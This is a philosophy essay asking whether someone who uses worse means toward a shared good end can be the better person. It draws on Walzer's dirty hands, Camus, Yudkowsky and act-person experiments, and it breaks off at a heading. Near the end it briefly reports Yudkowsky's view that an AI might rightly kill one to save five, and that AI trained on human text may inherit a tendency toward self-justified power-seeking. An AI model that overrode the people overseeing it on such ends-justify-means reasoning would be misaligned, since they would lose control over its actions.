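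If Bennett is right about the moralities, anyone who judges people by their principles alone seems forced to rank Edwards below Himmler. One way to avoid this is to distinguish Edwards's terminal values from what he inferred from them. A mild magistrate might agree with Edwards that punishments should be exactly as bad as crimes. They would then share a terminal value and disagree about God and about how bad it is to offend him. But Edwards also thought it fitting for the saved to feel no pity, which looks like a defect in what he cared about and not just in his theology.

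Philosophers have disputed Bennett's readings of both Huck and Himmler. Teichman (1975), in *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn*, understood him to mean that anyone who lets sympathy override morality also lets irrationality override reason, even if the result is good. Beehler (1981), in *Moral Delusion*, asked whether someone who thinks of morality as a set of accepted rules can allow that people are ever deluded about it. Beehler also doubted that Himmler was a moral zealot. When Kersten pleaded for Jewish lives, Himmler repeatedly answered that Hitler would have him hanged, which sounds more like fear than principle.

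In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Richard Holton re-examines the evidence about Himmler. Earlier in the speech that Bennett quotes, Himmler said that Germans owed decency only to people of their own blood and that it would be a crime to worry about anyone else. In 1928, long before the murders, Himmler discussed his stomach pains with his fiancée and blamed them on his efforts to discipline himself. Holton finds no evidence that Himmler ever felt sympathy for the people he persecuted. If Holton is right, we can't say in Himmler's favour that bad principles overruled decent feelings.

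Holton also thinks Huck is less sure of his wickedness than Bennett supposed. For a reading tour that began in 1895, Mark Twain added a line in which Huck says, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong." Twain introduced the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton thinks Huck already half recognises that his heart is giving him moral guidance. Arpaly replies that it doesn't matter whether she has interpreted the novel correctly, as long as a boy like the one she describes would deserve esteem. Holton answers that we need realistic examples, and he doubts that people often act for moral reasons without being at all aware of it.

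In a stronger objection, which Holton discusses, the philosopher Zoë Johnson King argues that if Huck has no idea he is doing the right thing, he does it by accident and so earns no moral credit. Holton thinks this goes too far. Most cyclists have no idea that they steer slightly to the right before turning left, yet they do it reliably, so it is no accident. A concern for other people might guide someone's conduct just as reliably, even if that person's principles were wrong.

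Bennett advised using sympathy as a check on principles. His example was the poet Wilfred Owen, who entered the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and became nearly a pacifist because of what he saw there. Bennett didn't think sympathy should always win, and he believed the Allies were right to fight the Second World War despite its horrors. But his advice helps us compare agents who share both an end and a bad plan. Imagine two inquisitors who both want to save souls and both order torture. One can hardly bear the screams, and the other doesn't mind them. They do equal harm now, but the troubled inquisitor has a concern that the other lacks, and it might one day make him question the plan. He seems better in character and perhaps a little safer to trust.

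### Careless beliefs about means

So far, we have assumed that Ana made an honest mistake. But in one version of the case she reached 0.6 because she skimmed the reports. Hurka thinks caring about a good includes wanting to know how to protect it. If a prosecutor could easily have found proof that a defendant was innocent and didn't bother to look, she can't have cared enough about not harming innocent people. Similarly, Ana's carelessness might show that she cares less about lives than Boris does.

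We can put a figure on this. Suppose that before reading the reports, Ana puts p at 0.6. She thinks there is a 2/3 chance that they will raise it to 0.8 and a 1/3 chance that they will lower it to 0.2. If she doesn't read them, she will choose the closure and expect to save 520 people. If she reads them and p rises to 0.8, she will choose the closure and expect to save 760. If p falls to 0.2, she will switch to the voluntary plan and save 300. Before reading, she should therefore expect to save

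2/3 × 760 + 1/3 × 300 ≈ 607.

By Ana's own estimate, reading the reports is worth about 87 lives. An agent who valued only lives would read them unless the delay would lead to more deaths than that, or she failed to see how useful they were. If Ana knew what was at stake and skipped them to get home for dinner, she valued her dinner above 87 lives, so she never shared all of Boris's terminal values, and the claim that they are equally good fails.

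Her defender can answer that carelessness has other causes. Arpaly calls a false belief dishonest if the agent wouldn't have held it had she cared about the right things. One of her examples is Solomon, who grows up in a remote farming community where he never reads a book by a woman or discusses science with one. He may honestly believe that women are worse at abstract thinking. If he still believes it after some time among the women who teach and study at a modern university, it has become a prejudice. But students who desperately want to pass calculus still make mistakes in it, and people who haven't slept make mistakes in all kinds of tasks. If Ana misread the reports after three nights without sleep, caring more wouldn't have helped her, and how much she cared may even be why she was still awake.

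Arpaly's test gives an odd result if Ana overestimated the danger because the thought of mass death terrified her. Her error would be a kind of motivated irrationality, which Arpaly usually treats as dishonest. But if Ana had cared more, she might have overestimated the danger even more. Too much concern for an end can distort beliefs about means, as can too little, so we have to know what caused the error before we can count it against her character.

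Ana's response to being corrected can also help show what she values. Arpaly met a Spanish nationalist who argued that Catalan is only a dialect, as if this made it wrong to encourage Catalan culture. Arpaly expects that the nationalist would find another dubious reason if she had to give up this one. If Ana accepted that p was 0.2 and immediately found a new argument for closing the city, we should suspect that she had wanted something besides saving lives.

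### Mistakes about right and wrong

Ana may also be wrong about lying. Philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance excuses people the way factual ignorance does. Someone who puts poison in a friend's tea, innocently believing it to be sugar, isn't to blame. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman think the same is true of someone who beats children, innocently believing it to be permissible. According to FitzPatrick's *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), this leads Rosen to conclude that whenever people are responsible for acting badly, they must at some point have acted against their own judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. Sincere fanatics would then be blameless unless they had knowingly done something wrong earlier, such as avoiding evidence.

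Arpaly replies that ignorance of the facts can remove credit as well as blame. Someone who gives a patient poison, honestly taking it for vitamins, doesn't deserve blame, and someone who gives vitamins, taking them for poison, doesn't deserve esteem. If moral ignorance worked the same way, it would excuse a Nazi who honestly believed he was doing right, but it would also deny Huck credit for protecting Jim, since Huck believes he is doing wrong. Arpaly is confident that Huck deserves esteem, so she concludes that even honest moral ignorance doesn't excuse. Zimmerman accepts the opposite conclusion and, according to Arpaly, even calls Huck blameworthy.

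If Holton is right that Huck is merely unsure, Huck is a poor example of ignorance. Arpaly also gives the example of Ted, who grew up believing it is wrong to drink or to buy anyone alcohol, but buys a friend a drink because it will cheer her up and help her talk through a crisis. It seems absurd to deny him credit. But a follower of Holton might say that Ted can see he is being kind, so he knows at least part of what makes his act right. Popular opinion gives Arpaly some support. In *Huck vs. Jojo*, Faraci and Shoemaker compared Huck with a dictator's son who has absorbed his father's values and tortures peasants on a whim. Arpaly reports that participants in their study regarded characters like Huck as quite praiseworthy, though imperfect.

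This dispute doesn't help us rank Ana and Boris, because neither sees anything wrong with a lie apart from its effects. If they are mistaken, either moral ignorance excuses them both or they both lack a concern they ought to have. Only Ana has told a lie we could blame her for, but Boris would have told it too if he had put p at 0.6. The dispute matters more when we compare Ana with Farah, who objects to lying itself. Rosen could say that Ana isn't to blame for lacking Farah's scruple, but Farah might still be the better person.

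People may also judge Ana less harshly if everyone in her profession tells such lies. Arpaly suggests that we often judge people by comparing them with whoever would probably have been in their place, as baseball analysts compare a player with an available replacement. This would explain why we can admire a grandfather who hit his children when most fathers did. Such comparisons affect how readily we call someone good, but they can't place Ana above Boris if we compare both with the same colleagues.

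### Good intentions and real harm

The philosopher Roger Crisp thinks intentions matter much less than most people suppose. In a 2012 post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, he imagined two worlds. In one, somebody causes an innocent being real suffering, by accident and without negligence. In the other, many people try to inflict much worse suffering on many innocent beings, but something always stops them. Crisp agrees that the world of failed attackers is morally worse, in that it contains more that deserves blame. But he thinks the world with the accident is worse overall, however many failed attackers there are, because someone in it actually suffers. He contrasts this with Cardinal Newman's belief that one minor sin is worse than any amount of human pain.

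In the discussion below the post, Crisp went further and said that bad intentions don't matter in themselves. He thought we should condemn them because they tend to have bad results, and that blame is only a way of influencing behaviour. He accepted that this would commit him to blaming innocent people in some situations. On his view, neither Ana's nor Boris's love of human life has value in itself.

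Someone who judges agents by what they value can accept most of this. Crisp asks which world we should bring about, and answering that doesn't settle which people are better. We can prefer the world of failed attackers and still think everyone in it is a worse person than the one who caused the accident. Several readers objected that intentions are a good guide to results, since someone who wants a dying partner to be free of pain is more likely to bring that about than someone who wants to inherit quickly. Crisp agreed, but said that in that case the results are mainly what matters.

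We can test Crisp's stronger claim by supposing that nobody in either world is ever harmed or ever learns what anyone else intends. In one world, everybody wishes everyone else well, and in the other, everybody secretly plots against everyone else and fails. Most people would probably choose the first, which suggests that they give intentions at least some weight. Crisp could reply that we have learned to dislike bad intentions because they usually cause harm, and that we still dislike them even where they can't. The test is therefore not decisive, but it makes his stronger claim harder to accept than his original one.

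Hurka's view lies between Crisp's and Newman's. He argues that an attitude always has less value than its object, so one person's compassion for another's pain is never as good as the pain is bad. On this view, Ana's concern for a thousand people is worth something, but less than their lives. Hurka needn't agree with Crisp that the number of failed attackers makes no difference, because he compares each attitude only with its own object. A great deal of failed malice might still be worse than one small accidental injury. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends a more ambitious, Aristotelian position against Hurka, on which the value of virtue differs in kind from that of good states of affairs and is in some sense greater.

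Even if Ana's motive has great value, she can't use it as an argument for the closure. Hurka points out that when we are deciding what to do, the value of our own present motives will hardly ever change the answer. If one outcome is better than another, it is also better to want it more, so counting the motive only adds value to the option that was already better. If the evidence favours the voluntary plan, Ana's concern for human life is a reason for her to support Boris.

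## Judging the opponents by their means

Ana and Boris value the same thing, so they differ most visibly in what each is prepared to do. Ana would deceive a city and close it by force, and Boris would stop her. We usually count lying and coercion against whoever uses them, even when the aim is good. But some political philosophers hold that a leader who does wrong for a good end can be better than an equally well-meaning colleague who refuses.

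### The guilty politician

Michael Walzer (1973) gives the best-known version of this argument in *Political Action*. He imagines a politician who wins office during a long colonial war by promising peace. When the politician arrives in the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels, he learns that bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city and will explode within 24 hours. A captured rebel leader knows or probably knows where they are. The politician orders his men to torture the prisoner, although he believes that torture is always wrong and often said so in his campaign.

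Walzer thinks that this may be the right thing to do in utilitarian terms, and that a politician who refused might fail in the duties of his office. But he also thinks that ordering the torture is a moral crime, whatever good comes of it. The politician is therefore guilty and should believe that he is. Augustine's soldier, by contrast, could grieve over killing in a just war without believing he had done wrong. The politician's willingness to bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is a good man and still fit for politics. Walzer calls this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

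Suppose a colleague with the same aims and the same horror of torture refuses to give the order, and the bombs go off. On Walzer's view, the politician who used the worse means was better suited to the office. His advantage over this colleague comes entirely from the people he saved and his duty to protect them, since both have the same scruples. His guilt makes him better only than a third politician who would order the torture without a qualm.

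Ana wouldn't pass Walzer's test. She objects to lying only for its effects, so if she expects the lie to save lives, she has nothing to feel guilty about. Farah, who values the council's honesty as much as 50 lives, would regret the lie but think it right on balance. Walzer's argument better fits Greta, another councillor, who shares Ana's beliefs about the disease but thinks that officials wrong the public by deceiving it, even to save lives. If Greta tells the lie anyway and holds herself guilty, she has dirty hands in Walzer's sense.

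A utilitarian could say that Greta is merely confused. On this view, a rule against lying summarizes what has worked in the past, and someone who breaks it after careful thought might even feel proud. Walzer answers that people don't defend themselves this way. When Hamlet says he must be cruel only to be kind, he claims that his cruelty will do good but doesn't deny that it is cruel. A subtler utilitarian might welcome Greta's guilt because guilt makes people slow to break useful rules. Walzer replies that the more fully she accepted this explanation, the less guilty she would feel, because it implies that she did nothing wrong.

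He illustrates the difference with firing squads in which some rifles hold blanks, so that no member knows whether he fired a fatal shot. Not knowing may comfort a man who thinks the execution is right but recoils from killing. If it also comforts a man who thinks the prisoner is innocent, that belief can't have been morally serious.

Guilt is poor evidence of character because other people can't check it. Walzer suspects the politician who constantly suffers for his crimes of masochism or hypocrisy. Murderers can also treat their own distress as a virtue, as Himmler did in a speech praising SS men for having stayed decent among the corpses. Walzer would therefore like other people to set a penalty, although he admits that no authority exists to impose it. *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023) reports that other philosophers reject this. Neil Levy argues that the politician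 had no real chance to act morally and so isn't to blame, and Tamar Meisels argues that it is wrong to punish someone for what we would have wanted them to do. But a penalty would have one practical advantage, because an official who would torture a prisoner to save a city but wouldn't risk prison to do it probably doesn't believe the city is in danger.

### Can an act be both justified and wrong?

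Many philosophers think Walzer's position contradicts itself, because ordering the torture can't be wrong if the politician ought to order it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes Kai Nielsen, who calls the idea "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". Nielsen thinks the politician should choose the lesser of two evils, and that he will feel guilty afterwards but won't be guilty.

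Defenders of dirty hands usually reply with what Nick and de Wijze call the "Remainder Thesis", which holds that even the right choice in a dilemma may involve a wrong that the justification doesn't cancel. Stephen de Wijze, whom Tillyris quotes in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, rejects the assumption that every moral conflict has a perfect solution, as a mathematical puzzle does. He thinks a politician who makes such a choice should feel "tragic-remorse", acknowledging both the violation and the evil circumstances, created by others, that made it necessary. This should lead him to explain himself and to repair what harm he can.

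Someone who acts justifiably can still owe compensation to the person they harm. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. She owes the owner compensation, though few people would say she did wrong. The prisoner has at least this sort of claim because, as Walzer points out, he doesn't deserve torture even if he deserves punishment. The two sides disagree about whether he can also complain that the politician wronged him. It seems natural to say that he can, and this is consistent if "justified" describes what the politician had most reason to do and "wrong" describes how he treated the prisoner.

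This dispute matters less for ranking the two politicians than it might seem to. If Nielsen is right, the politician who orders the torture isn't guilty, but it remains true that he does the right thing and his colleague doesn't. Walzer thinks the colleague keeps his hands clean, but Christina Nick argues that once someone faces such a choice, both options violate an important value. Anyone who wants to rank the colleague higher needs to show that the torture wasn't justified.

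### What a newspaper reader should hope for

The case for using harmful means looks stronger from a bystander's point of view. Philosophers often discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone on a footbridge pushes another person into its path. Suppose a newspaper reader sees a headline about a real case but doesn't yet know how it ended. Should she hope that the person on the bridge let the five die, or killed one to save them?

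It seems that a decent reader would hope to learn that one person was killed rather than that five died, assuming no greater harm followed. Many people who think it wrong to push would agree that one deliberate killing is no worse an event than five deaths. So if pushing is wrong, decent people will hope that others do wrong. They might even have reason to want schools to teach a morality that permits pushing, as long as the pupils would apply it competently. Some consequentialists conclude that either their theory is correct or well-meaning people should regret morality.

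Someone who thinks it wrong to push can accept that the reader should hope for fewer deaths, because it doesn't follow that anybody was entitled to bring this about by killing. The hope is also weak evidence about the character of the person on the bridge. If a burglar wakes a family whose house is on fire, we can be glad he broke in without thinking well of him. Similarly, the reader could hope that the person on the bridge pushed and later be dismayed to learn how readily they did it. So the newspaper case supports the claim that the agent who uses worse means can be better in effect, but not that this agent has the better character.

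The reader also knows more than the person on the bridge did. Let q be the probability that a body would stop the trolley, and e the probability that the five would otherwise escape. Pushing costs one life and saves 5q(1 − e) lives on average, so it reduces the expected number of deaths only if

5q(1 − e) > 1.

If the trolley is certain to kill the five and a body is certain to stop it, the left side is 5. If q is 0.4 and e is 0.6, the left side is 0.8, and pushing makes things worse on average. A reader of the headline compares two known outcomes, while the person on the bridge had to estimate both probabilities in a few seconds.

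### Constraints, and the children in the carriage

A constraint forbids certain acts even when they would have the best results, including when one such act would prevent several others. Suppose a gang will murder five hostages unless a bystander murders a sixth person. Someone who only wanted as few murders as possible would commit this one, but a constraint against murder forbids it. Critics find this irrational, because if murder is so terrible, we should want fewer murders. Defenders can answer that the sixth person has a claim against the bystander not to be murdered, and that the gang can't cancel this claim by threatening others.

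According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who believe in absolute constraints usually apply them to only a few acts, such as rape and the intentional killing of innocent people. Others hold that violating a constraint becomes permissible once enough is at stake. If the threshold for killing an innocent person were 1,000 lives, it would be wrong to kill one to save 900 but permissible to kill one to save 1,100. On this view, unlike Walzer's, violating the constraint is not wrong at all once the threshold has been passed.

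Walzer later set a very high threshold, arguing that only a "supreme emergency", such as the one he thought Britain faced early in the Second World War, could justify deliberately killing civilians. The encyclopedia describes this as a retreat from his original article, in which even a corrupt deal to win an important election could be right. But in an interview that Nick and de Wijze quote, Walzer agrees that the threshold is lower in peacetime.

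In Camus's play *Les justes* (1949; in English, *The Just Assassins*), two members of a revolutionary group disagree about whether they may kill children in order to assassinate a Russian grand duke. Kaliayev is about to throw the bomb when he sees the duke's young niece and nephew in the carriage, and he holds back. His comrade Stepan is furious and says that thousands of Russian children will go on dying of hunger because Kaliayev spared these two. Kaliayev answers that he won't strike his brothers for the sake of a distant city he isn't sure of. He soon gets a second chance and kills the duke. In prison he refuses to betray the others, and he wants to die for the murder he has committed.

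Kaliayev's constraint is narrow, since he is willing to kill the duke. It also sets the group back very little, because they kill him a short time later without harming the children. Killing the children was therefore not necessary to kill the duke, although nobody could have been sure of that when the carriage passed. Stepan's larger claim, that sparing the children would leave thousands to starve, depends on a revolution that nobody in the group could predict.

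However, Kaliayev and Stepan may not share a terminal value. *Camus and Political Violence* (2018) treats Kaliayev as central to Camus's limited defence of political violence, and quotes Camus's description of the revolution as a necessary means. In the play, Kaliayev says he joined the revolution because he loves life, while Stepan says he loves justice, which is above life. If Stepan would sacrifice any number of living people to justice, he and Kaliayev support the same revolution for different ends.

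Walzer finds Camus's view attractive because Kaliayev accepts execution for the killing, much as people who break an unjust law may accept their punishment. An assassin who has to die for his murder can't murder again, and his death shows that he isn't killing for personal gain. But it doesn't show that the murder was needed, and Stepan might be just as willing to die after killing the children.

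### Extremism in a good cause

Stepan's fault may lie in how he holds his convictions. In *Moral Extremism*, Case (2020) argues that extremism is a vice even in people whose cause is good. An extremist is so strongly invested emotionally in a moral conviction that she can't or won't weigh competing moral considerations or look at evidence that might lead her to qualify it. Case cites Thomas Aquinas's observation that a blind horse falls harder the faster it runs. Speed is good in a horse that can see, and strong convictions may likewise be good in someone who reflects on them.

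One of Case's examples is American alcohol prohibition. The government required manufacturers to add poisons to industrial alcohol to deter people from drinking it, and many drank it anyway. In New York City alone, 400 people died from it in 1926 and 700 the following year. Wayne Wheeler, the de facto leader of the Anti-Saloon League, remarked that anyone who drank it was a "deliberate suicide". Wheeler wanted to end the suffering that alcohol caused. Case doesn't think he wanted these deaths, but suggests that the strength of his conviction kept him from giving them their proper weight.

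Case also compares John Brown and Frederick Douglass, who both opposed slavery. In Kansas in 1856, Brown led a small group that abducted five supporters of slavery at night and killed them, hacking some with broadswords. The killings seem to have provoked more violence instead of deterring it. Three years later Brown raided the federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start a slave rebellion. Douglass had warned him that troops would quickly surround him, as they did, but Brown wouldn't listen. The first person to die in the raid was a free black man whom one of Brown's men shot by mistake.

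John Quincy Adams, a former president, had almost the opposite flaw. In 1841 he persuaded the Supreme Court to free Africans who had rebelled aboard the slave ship *Amistad*. He thought slavery evil, but couldn't bring himself to condemn every slave owner he knew as a "Man-Stealer". Committed abolitionists understandably criticised him for wavering. Case thinks this caution may have made him a more effective advocate, and credits him with not wanting to condemn people who were somehow blind to the wrong they did.

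Case admires Brown's courage and accepts that the raid helped to end slavery, but attributes that effect largely to luck. He doesn't know whether it would be better to have more people like Brown or more like Adams, and suggests that a society may need some of each. Still, Brown ignored a well-informed friend who shared his aim and told him his plan would fail, so even someone who wants slavery abolished as much as Brown did has a reason not to trust his judgment about when to use violence.

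Ana's lie alone doesn't make her an extremist in Case's sense. She has weighed the expected deaths on both sides, and she would give up the closure if p fell below 5/12. But if she were so sure of her cause that she stopped reading new reports after announcing that the danger was certain, she would begin to resemble Brown.

### Distrusting one's own reasons

Douglass could see Brown's fault, but people may be unable to detect this sort of error in themselves. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation. Revolutionaries often sincerely believe at first that they are better than the corrupt people in power, then end up just as corrupt, though they need not have planned to. If ancestors who took power for the good of the tribe and then used it for themselves left more children, their descendants may inherit both the sincere belief and the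 later behaviour. Such a person will feel that seizing power is best for everyone, but the feeling will be poor evidence that it is.

Yudkowsky concludes that people need rules against the acts they are most likely to misjudge. One such rule, meant to serve the tribe, forbids cheating to gain power, even when the tribe would benefit. If the rule covered only cases where seizing power *seemed* to benefit the tribe, everyone tempted to break it would reply that in their case it really would. He defends such rules because people who follow them will do less harm than people who trust themselves to make exceptions, not because he thinks the rules are right in themselves.

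We can work through an example. If the correct value of p is 0.6, Ana's closure saves 220 more lives in expectation than the voluntary plan, and if it is 0.2, the closure saves 260 fewer. Imagine 100 emergencies in which an official considers a lie of this kind. The lie is worth telling in 10 of them, and officials judge correctly 80% of the time:

| | Lie would help | Lie would do harm |
|---|---|---|
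| Official decides to lie | 8 | 18 |
| Official decides not to lie | 2 | 72 |

Of the 26 officials who decide to lie, only 8 are right. Those 8 save 8 × 220 = 1,760 lives and the other 18 lose 18 × 260 = 4,680, so a rule forbidding all such lies would save a net 2,920 lives. Trusting the officials' judgment would do as well as the rule only if they judged correctly about 91% of the time. This result doesn't depend on anyone being selfish, or on Yudkowsky's account of evolution, for which he gives little evidence. Harmful means are seldom worth using, so even fairly good judges will often be wrong when they think they have found an exception. If officials also favor plans that give them more power, the rule's advantage is larger.

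Yudkowsky considers one way of applying this to the footbridge, which is to say that a human can't be as certain as the example requires, and that killing the one person would be right only for artificial minds that power doesn't corrupt. He regards this answer as a dodge, because real life can force such choices on people. But he thinks a well-designed AI could be right to sacrifice one person to save five, since the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation that wouldn't appear in its code by itself. An AI that learns from human writing may still pick up that tendency, because the writing is full of self-justification.

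The same suspicion can apply to refusing. Yudkowsky notes that if minds exaggerated the harm their self-serving acts did to others, they would need the opposite rule, that the ends don't forbid the means. Officials who are blamed more for harmful acts than for harmful inaction may resemble such minds in one respect, because they may find it too easy to believe that nothing drastic is needed. Boris should therefore ask whether his veto protects the city or only protects him from blame.

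Many utilitarians accept ordinary norms for similar reasons. They distinguish the standard that makes an act right, such as its expected value, from the method people should use to choose. Similarly, an archer trying to hit a target in the wind aims to one side of it. J. L. Mackie listed reasons why utilitarians don't calculate case by case. People often lack the time and information, their interests distort their judgment, and others may use a justified exception as a precedent for an unjustified one. People who might break a promise whenever doing so seems better also force everyone else to take precautions against them. So a prudent utilitarian who cared only about saving lives would usually tell the truth, even when a quick estimate suggested that lying would save more.

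Critics doubt that people would remain this prudent when the stakes are very high. If someone believes that money for the right research could prevent human extinction, stealing it may seem worthwhile even if the theft will probably fail. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, publicly supported effective altruism before a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and some critics blamed this kind of reasoning. Defenders reply that high stakes make it more important to choose means that work. In the council's case, multiplying every number of lives by a thousand would leave the rule against lying ahead by the same proportion. High stakes favour the harmful plan only if they increase its gains from success by a larger factor than its losses from failure. An agent strongly attached to the plan will find it easy to believe that this condition is met.

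### Was the harm necessary, and could the agent know?

Walzer and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Walzer concedes that politicians commit crimes they "only think ought to be committed", and he doesn't want them to do so too quickly or too often. Yudkowsky concedes that killing one person to save five could be right for minds that make accurate estimates. Both allow that harmful means may be right when they are necessary and the agent knows it. They differ mainly over how often real people are in that position. Neither condition matters to someone like Dmitri, who won't lie under any circumstances, so no evidence about the disease would change his verdict on Ana.

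In Walzer's torture case, torture is "necessary" only if five things are true: the police have the right man, he knows where the bombs are, he will tell the truth under torture, the police will then reach the bombs in time, and no gentler method would work. If each of these is 80% likely and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who only counts lives might still think that is enough, but it is far from the certainty that philosophers usually build into such examples. The philosopher Henry Shue once accepted that torture might be permissible in extreme cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later dismissed these stories as "dreamland" and came to oppose torture without exception in practice.

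Ana also has to show that she needed the lie as well as the closure. Suppose she could have closed the city while admitting that the council only suspected the danger. Fewer people would have obeyed, so the closure would have saved 800 lives if the disease was airborne, and still lost 200 if it wasn't. At her own p of 0.6, this honest closure would save

0.6 × 800 − 0.4 × 200 = 400

lives in expectation. Her plan is 220 lives better than Boris's, but the lie accounts for only 120 of these. If the threshold for lying to the public were 200 lives, she could pass it by comparing her plan with his, but not by comparing it with the best honest plan. People who share an end may forget to make the second comparison, because they are arguing with each other's proposals.

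Someone who pleads necessity also has to explain how it arose. The encyclopedia argues that leaders who claim they had no choice should try to change the circumstances that left them without one, and that their plea is unconvincing if they don't. If the council needs to lie in every outbreak because nobody believes its honest warnings, Ana ought to be working to restore public trust, and more lies would make that harder.

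Whether Ana was in a position to know depends partly on who could check her reasoning. If independent experts had read the same reports, agreed that p was 0.6 and found no honest plan that would do nearly as well, she would have a strong case for overruling Boris. But lying to the public makes her reasoning harder to check, because a doctor outside the council who might have noticed a mistake in her estimate hears only that the danger is certain. Ana's confidence can't replace that check, since she might feel just as confident if she had misread the reports.

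## How people separate a bad act from a bad person

If the people of Ana's city found out about her lie, they might ask whether she did wrong and also what sort of person would tell such a lie. In experiments, people sometimes judge one act less wrong than another but think it shows a worse character. Psychologists call this an act-person dissociation. Anyone who judges this way already accepts that the person who acts worse can have the better character.

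### The girlfriend and the cat

Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, asked 68 students to compare two men who had each learned that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat up his girlfriend, and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. The students answered on scales from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers meant a harsher judgment of the man who beat the cat. Their average for the acts was 3.04, so they thought it more immoral to beat the girlfriend. Their average for the men's characters was 4.47, so they thought worse of the man who beat the cat. Individually, 76% of the students showed this split.

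People sometimes judge cases differently when they see them side by side than when they see them separately, because the comparison encourages them to apply explicit rules. In a second study, 273 adults therefore each read about only one of the men and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100. Average wrongness ratings were 73.0 for beating the cat and 80.0 for beating the girlfriend. Average ratings for bad character were 61.4 for the man who beat the cat and 51.0 for the man who beat the girlfriend. Comparing the two men can't explain why the one whose act was rated worse got the better character rating, because each participant read about only one of them.

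However, the character questions were mostly about cruelty and lack of feeling, for example how sadistic each man was and whether he had normal human feelings. A participant could think the man who beat the cat was more disturbed without thinking he was the worse person overall.

In *Beyond Purity*, Giner-Sorolla and Chapman (2016) registered their plan and then repeated the first study with 87 American adults. They found the same split, but both averages were closer to the midpoint, at 3.43 for the acts and 4.31 for character. The effects were small, with the character average a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint and the act average 0.30, according to a later *Corrigendum*. Participants also looked at photographs of angry and disgusted faces and said which man made them feel more of each emotion. They tended to feel more disgust at the man who beat the cat and more anger at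 the man who beat his girlfriend. Giner-Sorolla and Chapman suggest that disgust responds mainly to bad character and anger to bad acts, though in this study both emotions went with harsher ratings of the act.

### Why some acts reveal more than others

Tannenbaum and colleagues explain the split by saying people treat acts as evidence about whoever commits them. An act can be strong evidence of bad character without doing much harm. Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 are callous. Under some provocation, 20% of the callous people and 2% of the others would commit a very harmful act. Only 5% of the callous people and 0.1% of the others would commit a less harmful act. Then 200 callous people and 180 others would commit the more harmful act, so someone who commits it has about a 53% chance of being callous. Only 50 callous people and 9 others would commit the less harmful act, so someone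 who commits that one has about an 85% chance of being callous.

The less harmful act is also rarer in this example, and people draw stronger conclusions from rare behaviour. But if 1% of callous people and 1% of everyone else would do something, doing it is rare but isn't evidence of callousness. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked whether rarity could explain their result. The students thought that beating a cat was less common than beating a girlfriend, but those who thought it especially rare didn't judge the man's character more harshly, and the split remained after a statistical adjustment for rarity. This is a fairly weak check, because the students largely agreed about which act was rarer, and ratings that hardly vary can't explain much.

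According to Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, people also learn more about someone's character from a decision made quickly or one that involves personal sacrifice. They learn less from a good deed than from a bad one, because the good deed may be an attempt to impress others. In one experiment in their review, participants thought assaulting a coworker was more immoral than muttering a racial slur about him. Yet they thought the slur showed worse character, even though nobody heard it, and they were less willing to be friends with the man who used it.

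Uhlmann and colleagues argue that such judgments are often reasonable rather than mistakes about harm. They point out that cruelty to animals predicts other antisocial behaviour. But to show that participants were right about the two men, we would also need to know that beating a cat predicts such behaviour better than beating a girlfriend does.

People will pay more to avoid someone whose character worries them. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 81 adults to choose between two candidates for chief executive. One wanted a salary of $2 million a year, and the other wanted $1 million and a signing bonus worth $40,000. Participants preferred the cheaper candidate if he asked for the bonus in cash, but not if he asked for a marble table of the same value. They opposed him most strongly when he wanted his portrait engraved on the table. They found the request for a table more revealing than the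 one for a high salary, though that perception accounted for only about a fifth of the effect on their judgments.

A councillor's reputation might suffer in the same way. If Ana used the emergency to get herself a better office, people might judge her more harshly for it than for an honest error that killed people.

### Approving of the choice but not the person

Experiments by Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum (2013), described by Uhlmann and colleagues, suggest that people who approve of the closure may still not think well of Ana, despite her defender's hopes. Participants read about passengers on a sinking lifeboat who threw an injured man overboard to save the rest. Participants thought this was the right thing to do but thought worse of the passengers who did it, partly because the passengers might have been trying to save themselves.

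Selfishness can't explain the results of another experiment, about a hospital administrator who could either pay for one boy's expensive operation or buy equipment that would save many people later. Participants praised the decision to buy the equipment, but they thought the administrator who made it had a worse character than one who paid for the operation, because he seemed to lack empathy. They still rated him a better leader.

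If people judged Ana similarly, those who accepted her estimate of 0.6 might say she chose rightly and should run the council, but still think her colder than Boris. She would then be better than him in one sense and worse in another. Walzer's politician at least feels guilty, whereas the administrator's apparent lack of feeling counted against him.

There is good evidence that at least one split of this kind is robust. In *The Pipeline Project* (2015), Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues report how 25 research groups repeated ten unpublished studies by Uhlmann and his collaborators, testing each finding on at least 1,542 people in total. In one study, participants compared a medical researcher who experiments on animals with a pet groomer. They thought the researcher's acts more praiseworthy but the researcher a worse person. This result met all five of the project's main criteria for a successful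 replication, including that the combined effect was statistically significant and didn't differ reliably from the original. Four of the ten findings failed at least one criterion.

However, the original researchers chose the laboratories and supplied the materials. The replications therefore show that people reliably judge this researcher and this groomer in this way, but they are weaker evidence about other pairs. People also don't always judge an act and the person who does it differently. Uhlmann and colleagues mention a study of short selling, which means betting that a share price will fall, where participants rated the practice and the people who engaged in it almost identically. Opinions of a person can also change opinions of an act. Participants judged defacing a picture of Martin Luther King Jr. more harshly if they had first thought about the character of the person who did it.

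### Doing what one believes is wrong

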